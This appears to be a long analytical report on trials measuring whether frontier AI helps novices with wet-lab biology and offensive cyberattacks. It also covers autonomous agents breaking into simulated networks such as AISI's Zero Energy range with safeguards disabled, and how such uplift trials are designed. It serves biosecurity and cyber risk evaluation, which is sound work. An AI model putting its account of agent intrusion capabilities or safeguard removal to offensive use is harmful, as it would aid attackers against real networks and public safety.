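Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI, then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. Safety officers watched them, but nobody taught them.

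The five tasks were handling small amounts of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. They stand in for skills someone would need to make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody's work could produce anything dangerous.

Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from. The models ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, so the trial didn't test safeguards.

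Participants couldn't email an expert, post a question on a forum or study at home, which made the task harder than it would be in real life. But they also had a fully equipped laboratory and free materials, and didn't have to avoid police attention, which made it much easier.

### How the two groups did

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 people without it (6.6%) completed the main sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

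The results look a little better for AI when the tasks are considered separately. The success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the numbers of attempts come from Hong and colleagues.

| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI | Median attempts with AI | Median attempts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 5 | 8 |
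| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 3 | 4 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 2 | 2 |

None of these differences in success is statistically significant by the usual standard, though the difference for growing cells comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two sets of participants without adjusting for the number of tests, so one significant result could be due to chance.

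The more surprising result may be that 55% of the internet-only group managed to grow cells in eight weeks with no mentor and no AI, since this skill was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge that people learn from a mentor. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, and this result supports that argument for one basic skill. The main sequence supports it much less, since 94% of participants failed to complete it.

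AI also seems to have saved time on growing cells. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, while the internet-only group reached that point on day 45. On average, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner, with a confidence interval from one day to eleven. That average counts people who never succeeded as finishing when the trial ended, so part of the six-day difference comes from more people in the AI group succeeding rather than from faster work. The time to complete the main sequence hardly differed between the groups.

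The numbers of attempts also need careful interpretation because they appear to cover only people who eventually succeeded, which leaves out anyone who failed repeatedly and gave up. Still, AI users needed fewer attempts at the two tasks that most people completed, and the number of attempts is the trial's most direct measure of learning through repeated attempts.

### Getting further without finishing

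Someone who completes most of a task and then runs out of time counts as a failure, just like someone who never starts. To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on every step except the last step of assembling DNA.

This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the steps aren't independent. A person who gets far into a task counts towards every step on the way, so a few good participants can put their group ahead on all of them. In a statistical model that accounts for this, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That is decent evidence that AI gave some benefit, but only weak evidence of how much.

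Each task also had a milestone, and in three of the four tasks more people reached it with AI than without. In the measuring task, for example, 18% reached it with AI and 9% without. The milestone for producing the virus measured something different from the final test, so it wasn't really a halfway point. More people in the AI group passed the final test than reached the milestone.

In the DNA task, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials earlier than the internet-only group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Starting early on the wrong plan helps someone learning by trial and error only if they can tell from the failure what was wrong with the plan.

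### What nine completions can show

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would complete the main sequence without AI and 40% with it. Seventy-five people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the completion rate was 6.6%, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

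Different outcomes for one or two people could also have reversed the main result, as Active Site points out. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the completion rates would have been 7.8% with AI and 6.6% without.

The few who finished were probably unusually able. If success at one task were unrelated to success at another, the completion rate would be the product of the rates in the table, about 2% with AI and 1% without. The actual rates were much higher, partly because people had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, and probably also because the same people did well at several tasks. Random assignment usually divides able people fairly evenly, but with so few, one group can easily get a couple more than the other.

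Hong and colleagues also analyzed all five tasks together using a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values and updates it using the data. The estimate for a task with few successes also draws on data from the other tasks, and the model accounts for differences in participants' skill. The estimated uplift ratio for the main sequence is 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped at all. For a similar task that wasn't in the trial, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

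The estimate for the main sequence is above 1 even though fewer people completed it with AI. Because the AI group did better on most of the separate tasks, the model attributes its lower completion rate to chance. That is reasonable if AI helps about equally with different tasks, but the DNA task gives some reason to doubt that it does. Hong and colleagues also added this analysis after the trial, once the low completion rates had made their planned tests uninformative.

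The upper end of the interval is more useful than the estimate because it suggests that these models were unlikely to make beginners much more than 2.6 times as successful at a typical task of this kind within eight weeks. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, which was done entirely on a computer, beginners with AI were right about three and a half times as often as those without it. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two trials, concludes that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It also notes that neither trial covers a beginner who plans the work with AI and has trained people or an automated laboratory carry it out.

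### Asking a model about a failure

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 messages a day, and 60% of them uploaded at least one image, which could show a problem that a beginner can't describe. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. People whose experiments are going badly have more to ask about, though, which could hide a benefit from asking more questions.

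Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Unlike most written replies, a video can show what a careful movement looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Hong and colleagues recorded whether people succeeded, how far they got, how long they took and how many attempts they made, but didn't directly measure whether AI helped them diagnose failures. If someone with AI grew cells on the third attempt instead of the fourth, the model may have explained a failure well, or it may have given better instructions at the start.

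*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on a study by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. It concentrates on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right components from a supplied set. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials chose the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, so most of them appeared to have failed for lack of manual skill.

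According to the notebooks, many people had requested several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 21%. The models had often given incorrect advice on which components to use, a choice that takes no manual skill.

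Participants in this task had good feedback to learn from. They could send off what they had made and get a detailed analysis within a day. Yet after up to eight weeks, nearly half of those who had requested materials were still using the wrong components. Some may have stuck with a model's first answer, while others may have moved from one wrong answer to another. Accurate feedback evidently wasn't enough when neither the participant nor the model could work out what to change.

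The effect of the bad advice is harder to measure, because the figures describe people who had AI, and people without it can also choose the wrong components. The internet-only group did about as well at this task, so the models' mistakes may have cancelled out help they gave elsewhere, or replaced mistakes people would have made anyway. The 41% also comes from people who chose correctly, and they may have been better at the manual work too.

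### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group succeeded, compared with one in the internet-only group.

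If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI helps, and Romero-Severson and colleagues say their pilot was too small to establish an effect.

People who failed could try again. On the second attempt, one of the four people who had failed without AI succeeded, as did one of the two who had failed with it. The paper gives the final total without AI as three out of five, but its account of the attempts adds up to two. The second attempts are a small test of recovery from failure, but they can't show how well someone recovers with AI alone, because an expert had advised people who were stuck.

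The pilot is more informative about how AI advice goes wrong. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, which repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away when they switched to o1, although some people found its replies so detailed that reading them slowed the work. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that a confident mistake in a laboratory can waste hours and lead people to improvise unsafely. A beginner can't spot a wrong choice of component as quickly as a missing button.

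Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers running such trials should concentrate on how AI helps or hinders people, and put less weight on statistical significance. The study of Active Site's notebooks shows the value of this approach, because it revealed where people failed, which the success rates alone did not. But without a reasonably large comparison group, a government can't use such observations to estimate how much more likely people are to succeed with AI. The difficulty of the tasks also made this hard to measure in both trials. Some people could complete the Los Alamos task without AI, which left less room for improvement, while Active Site's main sequence was so hard that almost nobody completed it.

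A literature review from mid-2026 found 11 trials that compared people's work on biology tasks with and without AI. Only these two took place in a laboratory. The others tested written answers, plans or predictions, and some found large benefits while others found little or none. The review concludes that any benefit to beginners in the laboratory is too small to be dangerous. The two trials can't support that conclusion, because neither was large enough to rule out that AI doubled the rate of success.

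### Models since 2025

Active Site tested models that developers have since replaced several times. No published trial seems to have repeated the test with 2026 models, so the evidence about those models is indirect.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle poorly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. This is a sensible inference for the DNA task, where many people failed because of a wrong choice. It is less clear for tasks where the models' advice was already adequate and people failed because they made mistakes carrying it out.

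Newer benchmarks also test models on something closer to diagnosis. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which an AI system has to interpret raw results from routine experiments. Raw results include irrelevant and ambiguous details that writers of troubleshooting questions usually remove. But somebody has already recorded these results properly, which beginners don't always do.

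Working out what went wrong is also different from deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to the older LAB-Bench) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had made a decision, and asked them to choose the next step. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met just over 40% of the criteria.

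Given a single sentence of guidance, the agents often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. A beginner probably couldn't supply that sentence, though an expert could. The low scores may still be weak evidence about beginners' work, because the decisions came from advanced research, where the laboratory's own choice may not have been the only good one. A beginner growing cells mostly needs standard corrections to common mistakes.

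In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the Active Site results were known: 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was a modest gain, with 12% completing the main sequence without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' predictions, 30% and 40%, were the furthest from the actual results. After learning the results, respondents gave a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would complete the sequence if the study were repeated with 2026 models.

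Their forecast isn't much of a guide to what a new trial would find, because they made it before the strongest models of 2026 existed and their earlier forecasts had been badly wrong in the other direction. But their answers show how much such a trial could matter. When asked to imagine that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they raised their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%.

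### METR's five lessons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published five lessons from the trial, mainly about how to get this sort of evidence in time to use it. One of the trial's organisers describes the lessons as personal views.

Long trials don't fit the schedules of AI companies, which may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year, alongside the faster tests that companies run on every model. The trials would show whether the faster tests can be trusted. If a trial revealed a problem, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released.

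METR acknowledges that this works only if the company can still change the model or how people use it, which it can't do once people have downloaded an open-weight model. Two trials a year might still be too few. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February, when the models were already dated.

Skilled staff are also scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it needed the full attention of four people for more than a year. This comparison slightly understates the trial's relative cost, since anyone can rerun a benchmark cheaply on a new model, whereas a new trial needs new participants. METR replies that models now beat most benchmarks within months, so benchmark makers soon have to replace them too.

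METR also warns that many important threat models will need trials that are much harder to run. Active Site tested whether beginners could carry out established procedures. A trial of whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would need participants who are hard to recruit, and its organisers would have to decide what counts as success at something nobody has done before. METR wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

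The fourth lesson is that a trial's result depends on both what a model can do and how well people use it, so it may underestimate the risk if people are still learning to use AI or if better tools appear later. METR adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials underestimate or overestimate real-world effects, and it recommends that governments consider them together with other evidence. The notebooks support this recommendation, because a company that relied only on the 5% and 7% figures would have missed that many failures came from mistakes a better model could avoid.

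Finally, METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows a need for them. Building and testing a good filter can take months, so a company that waits for proof of danger may have to choose between delaying a model and releasing it without adequate protection. Early filters will also block some legitimate scientific questions, though METR expects companies to make fewer of these errors with practice.

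### Beginners or experts?

Some critics argue that the Active Site trial studied the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before beginners do. On this view, experts may have had dangerous help for years by the time a trial with beginners finds a large effect. The critics also point out that past attackers have often had training. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme included people with graduate degrees, and a senior government researcher probably sent the anthrax letters that killed people in the United States in 2001.

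Some evidence suggests that training helps people use AI. The mid-2026 review describes a 2024 trial by OpenAI in which experts and students wrote plans with and without a model. With the model, experts scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, 33 biologists with doctorate-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, but even the best plans were not fully workable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may also gain more than complete beginners.

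None of this evidence comes from laboratory work. The review found no laboratory trial with anyone more experienced than a beginner. Active Site checked whether participants with slightly more biology experience benefited more from AI when growing cells, and found no sign that they did, but the trial excluded anyone with enough experience to make this a good test.

Whether beginners or experts benefit first from AI depends on what the model is good at and what each person lacks. A model that can explain only basic technique may help a beginner a great deal but add nothing for an expert who already knows it. An expert benefits when the model can help with the particular problem holding them back.

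A common argument for studying beginners is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, that would be 300 of the 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the 200,000 Americans with doctorates in biology. The two groups would produce the same expected number of successful attacks only if each expert were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each beginner.

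The larger number of beginners may not be a decisive reason to study them. If a beginner's chance of success were 1 in 100,000 and an expert's 1 in 50, an expert would be 2,000 times as likely to succeed, and experts as a group would be slightly more dangerous despite being fewer. The calculation also assumes that beginners and experts are equally likely to want to cause harm and that they work alone, but a group of beginners can recruit an expert.

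A trial with beginners can show whether AI increases the number of people who can do what specialists already do, while a trial with experts can show whether AI lets them do it faster or do something they couldn't do before. Active Site's trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It provides almost no evidence about whether AI would help a trained biologist who is stuck on one step and might need only a correct diagnosis of the problem.

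## What happens where a computer gives the feedback?

Someone learning to break into computers on a practice system often finds out within seconds whether an attempt has worked. A failed attempt costs little and ruins no materials, and the learner can restore the system and start again. An AI agent, a model connected to software so that it can act as well as answer, can try something, read the computer's response and try something else without a person involved. Evaluators can record every attempt and repeat the exercise as often as their budget allows, so the learning loop is easiest to measure in computer security.

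Where a computer gives the feedback, attempts can be cheap enough to repeat many times. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long run on a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. By comparison, Active Site's laboratory trial cost roughly $12,400 per participant.

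Fast feedback still leaves the learner with a diagnosis to make. An error message shows that something failed, and perhaps where, but rarely why.

### 157 people and three simulated attacks

AISI commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants included novices and people with a technical background. Half could use AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without AI.

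The challenges covered network operations, operating systems and software flaws. The researchers arranged them into three chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete simulated attack. They measured whether people completed a chain, how far they got, how quickly they worked and how often the models refused to help.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI, which left little chance of detecting any benefit. Aguirre and colleagues report that their estimates of uplift for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

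As a rough guide, if half the participants were novices, with about 39 in each group, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates could be as much as 22 points either way, so chance could fairly easily produce an 18-point gap. The margin on the contrast between novices and technical participants would be wider, at up to 31 points, and the observed contrast was only 13 points.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either. If AI helped some slower people to finish, their times would raise the AI group's average time, so the figures could understate the time AI saved.

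Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than an equal boost at every stage. In the baker's terms, AI may have lowered q, the chance of quitting after a failure, as well as raising p. The researchers therefore advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

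Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. RAND's estimates, unlike Active Site's, therefore reflect the models together with their safeguards.

Some evidence goes against the idea that novices gain most. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, analysed a three-day competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Since so few teams used AI, they probably weren't assigned to it at random and may have differed from the others in other ways. But supervising an agent may also take more expertise than asking a chatbot for an explanation.

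### The same challenges without the people

RAND soon had reason to doubt that its trial's results would last. In April 2026, its researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a product that lets Anthropic's models operate a computer, using two newer models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that the agents solved every challenge, taking less than an hour on each and costing less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process froze. The trial's participants had been given eight hours for the harder challenges and had almost never solved them.

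This comparison involves both newer models and an agent in place of the person. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, models six months newer than those in the trial could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. That is a big improvement, but perhaps not enough to explain such a reversal, so removing the person probably mattered too. An agent reads the computer's response directly, whereas a participant with a chatbot had to understand its advice, carry it out and describe what happened, and could make a mistake at each step.

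In one run, a model found a system that a different model had already partly broken into, and it used that progress to save time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a danger for companies that only partly repair their systems after an attack. It can also mislead evaluators, because an agent that builds on another's progress will look faster than it is.

### What does step 17 of 32 mean?

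RAND's challenges were fairly short. To see whether an agent can keep going for longer, evaluators use cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to work through in many stages. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

In July 2026, AISI and the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the range to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier. Kimi K3 completed the range in one run out of ten, whereas the two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven. The evaluators switched off the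 American models' safeguards for the comparison, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

The runs behind an average can differ widely. If ten runs averaged step 17 and one of them reached step 32, the other nine averaged only about 15. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, later steps also need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so an agent at step 17 has probably done much less than half of the work.

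The average says even less about recovery from errors. Suppose an agent gets each step right first time with probability a, and otherwise recovers from its mistake with probability r before its budget runs out. Its chance of getting past a step is then

s = a + (1 − a)r

and the average number of steps it completes is

s + s² + … + s³² = s(1 − s³²) / (1 − s)

An average of 17 requires s to be about 0.958. An agent could reach that by getting 95.8% of steps right first time and never recovering from a mistake, or by getting only 79% right first time but recovering from 80% of its mistakes. The second agent is much better at learning from failure, but both have the same average.

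The formula also suggests that the models differ by more than their averages of 17 and 28.5 indicate. An average of 28.5 requires s to be about 0.993, so the American models would have a 0.7% chance of getting stuck at any one step, a sixth of Kimi K3's 4.2%. If all the steps were equally hard, as these figures assume, the completion rates would be about 80% and 25%. The actual rates were somewhat lower, possibly because the last steps are harder.

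Evaluators can also look at how quickly an agent progresses. They measure this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and stop each run at 100 million. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI compared it with, then stalled around step 11. AISI warns that evaluators can't tell from such a record whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan. A higher token limit might also have let it get further. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that models kept getting further with more computing, with no sign of levelling off.

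To find out whether an agent recovers from failed approaches, someone has to read what it did. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, did this for Kimi K3 using the company's own challenges. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model interpreted feedback correctly and recovered from failed approaches, though it solved none of the challenges in a harder set. This is a judgement rather than a measured recovery rate, but it addresses the question more directly than step 17 does.

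According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models that do well on separate tasks commonly fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or fix errors that their own actions caused. Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate the risk. But a test that hides these failures should, if anything, make a model look more dangerous than it is.

### A network with no planted way in

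The Last Ones contains a route planted for the agent to find, while AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger protection and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve straight successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about three quarters, which would still be very high.

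*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which describes the agents forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and combining what they learned from different systems. The agents therefore completed the whole learning loop without a person. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models had a perfect success rate, so the difference between them shows only in cost and time, with GPT-6.2 Astra getting through the loop nearly three times as fast.

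The conditions favoured the agents in some ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended. The test shows what the models can do, but it didn't measure uplift, meaning how much they would help a human attacker.

### Faster, cheaper and more persistent

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found that AI agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more exhaustively, learned instantly from their failures and cost little to run. But the weaknesses they exploited weren't new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

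Persistence can make a large difference without any novelty. Suppose each attempt on a network has a 2% chance of success. By the baker's formula, a person with a 10% chance of giving up after each failure will eventually get in about 17% of the time. An equally skilled agent with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure will get in about 67% of the time.

The NCSC also noted that the agents are noisy and so easy to detect. If every attempt carries a 10% risk that defenders catch and stop the attacker, even an agent that never gives up succeeds only about 15% of the time. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has defenders who could catch the agent, so persistence helps an agent more in these tests than it would against a well-defended company. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders for this reason, though they acknowledge that this will be expensive and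 that the results will depend on how good the defenders are.

The NCSC's observation rests on incidents that organisations noticed and reported, not on a measurement of uplift. Noisy attacks are the most likely to appear among those incidents, so a quieter agent could be doing something more original without being noticed.

It may also describe only the models that attackers could easily get in the autumn. The agency says many attackers used cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, attackers could have models like those that solved Zero Energy, without the safeguards, by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the latest jumps on the same schedule. The NCSC also seems to have become more worried. Its *A major step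 change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, says AI progress is changing the risk calculus for all organisations.

### When failure is slow and hard to read

An agent's success on a simulated network does not mean that similar success will soon follow in a laboratory or a workshop, partly because an agent can make hundreds of attempts on the network in the time a beginner needs to find out whether one batch of cells has grown.

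Physical feedback is also harder to interpret. Suppose a beginner has a plan that is equally likely to be right or wrong. A wrong plan never works, and a right one works only 30% of the time because the beginner is clumsy. After one failure, the chance that the plan is right falls from 50% to 41%. It takes nine failures in a row to bring it below 5%, and at one attempt a week, that would take longer than the Active Site trial. On a practice network where a right plan always works, a single failure shows that the plan is wrong.

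A better model can't do much by reasoning harder when it doesn't yet have the information it needs. It could shorten the process of trial and error by suggesting a more revealing check or noticing something in a photograph, but somebody still has to do the check properly and report the result accurately.

Agents quickly overtook RAND's trial because everything the participants had been doing happened on a computer, so the agents could take over all of it. In a laboratory, a newer model could take over the planning but not, by itself, the manual work, so Active Site's results may not become outdated as quickly.

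Some digital tasks don't give clear feedback. A real intruder can't restore the victim's network after a mistake, may never learn why an attack stopped working, and can be arrested. The tests with agents remove all of these problems, so they may overstate how well the same process of trial, error and correction would work against a real target. For militant groups building weapons, a mistake can also be fatal.

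## How could evaluations include feedback from practice?

An evaluation that included feedback from practice would let people try what a model suggests, see it fail and go back to the model with the result. No public evaluation has covered the whole cycle of attempting a task, diagnosing failures, correcting them and retaining the lessons. Active Site's laboratory trial came closest, but it didn't directly measure how well participants diagnosed failures, or what they could still do without AI or teach to someone else. AISI's tests on simulated networks cover the steps from attempt to correction, but an AI agent carries them out and no person takes part.

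Researchers have published a fair amount on how to design uplift trials, but more on making valid comparisons than on tracking how people learn. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. The interviews covered 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants. Seven of the studies were about misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews may not reflect how companies run their own trials.

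### Who the participants represent

Zhang found that many company policies describe attackers vaguely, and offers a taxonomy to replace those descriptions. It describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI models, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels with fairly concrete criteria. For money, the lowest level is under $1,000 and the highest is over $10 million.

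The levels allow 12,500 combinations, far more than anyone could test, so a developer still has to decide which attackers matter most. But recording that choice before a trial would stop an evaluator from changing afterward which attacker the participants were meant to represent to suit the result.

Even Zhang doesn't apply the levels quite consistently. One profile is of a radicalised graduate researcher who has little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots, yet it puts this person on the second level of AI skill, which means running and controlling one's own models.

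Time matters most for trial and error. Zhang sets the levels partly from data on 272 American terrorism cases, in which half of the plots took more than about 95 days to plan and a quarter took more than 285. Active Site's trial lasted 56 days, so a patient group could recover from failures that would use up all of a volunteer's time. But the cases cover all kinds of terrorism, and plotters may have spent much of the time waiting, so the data don't show how long a group would spend learning a skill.

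Zhang suggests that when a test assumes an attacker with some expertise, evaluators should supply part of that expertise as hints. Otherwise, the test might record a failure at a step the attacker could manage alone. But hints can give too much away, because knowing which step to worry about is often most of what it takes to diagnose a problem.

### One person or a team

Participants in most of the published trials worked alone. Zhang warns that a test with one person in one session may understate what an organised group could do, and suggests several sessions in which participants divide the work. A team could also do worse than a person alone, because details can be lost when one member describes a failure to another. In Boko Haram, fighters passed questions to an AI team that may not have seen the failure itself. A trial with one participant can't reproduce that loss of detail.

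Testing people in teams makes a trial much less precise. If 150 people work alone, half of them with AI, the margin of error on the difference in success rates is at most about 16 percentage points either way. If the same people work in teams of five, there are only 15 teams on each side, and the margin grows to about 36 points.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees see tip-sharing among participants as a problem, because it can pass the benefits of AI to people who aren't supposed to have it. But members of a militant group learn from one another's failures by sharing tips. A trial that keeps participants apart gives a cleaner estimate for individuals but can't measure this shared learning.

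### Safeguards on or off

Active Site's participants used models without the developers' filters, while participants in RAND's cyber trial had to deal with refusals. A trial without safeguards estimates how much a model could help if someone removed or bypassed them. That is the right estimate for an open-weight model, which its developer can't change after release.

A trial with safeguards on shows what a product's users can get now, but the result may not last. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun to refuse many more requests since the interviewee's team started planning its cybersecurity study. The team no longer had access to the earlier version.

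A trial of only one kind can't show how much the safeguards achieve. A separate test of refusals is cheaper than another group of participants, but it doesn't show how many people rephrase the question, switch to another model or give up after a refusal.

### Choosing a harmless task

Romero-Severson and colleagues list five qualities of a good stand-in task. The first is safety, meaning that nothing dangerous should result even if participants make likely mistakes. The task should be so hard that very few people can complete it without AI, and it should resemble something the attacker in the threat model would need to do. It should divide into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next, and the results should depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement.

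A hard task is useful only if AI helps a reasonable number of people finish it. With 75 people in each group, if nobody finished without AI and seven people finished with it, that would be fairly strong evidence that AI helps. If five finished without AI and ten finished with it, the difference could easily be due to chance, even though the completion rate doubled.

Dividing a task into segments shows where people fail but removes some of the learning. If staff hand out a correct sample at the start of each segment, participants never have to trace a failure back to a mistake they made in an earlier segment.

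Nobody can ethically check how well a harmless task predicts success at a harmful one. An interviewee in a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift". Another suggested asking experts before a trial how well its task represents the real one and what they would conclude from each possible result. This would make it harder to blame the task for an unwelcome result afterwards, though it wouldn't make the task more realistic.

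The same interviewee pointed out that researchers have to narrow the possible routes to harm in order to study any of them. If AI doesn't help with one route, it may still help with another.

### Which outcome to measure

Completing the task is the outcome closest to actual harm, but a trial in which few people finish gives little information about completion. Time and the number of attempts give more detail, as long as these measures include people who never succeed.

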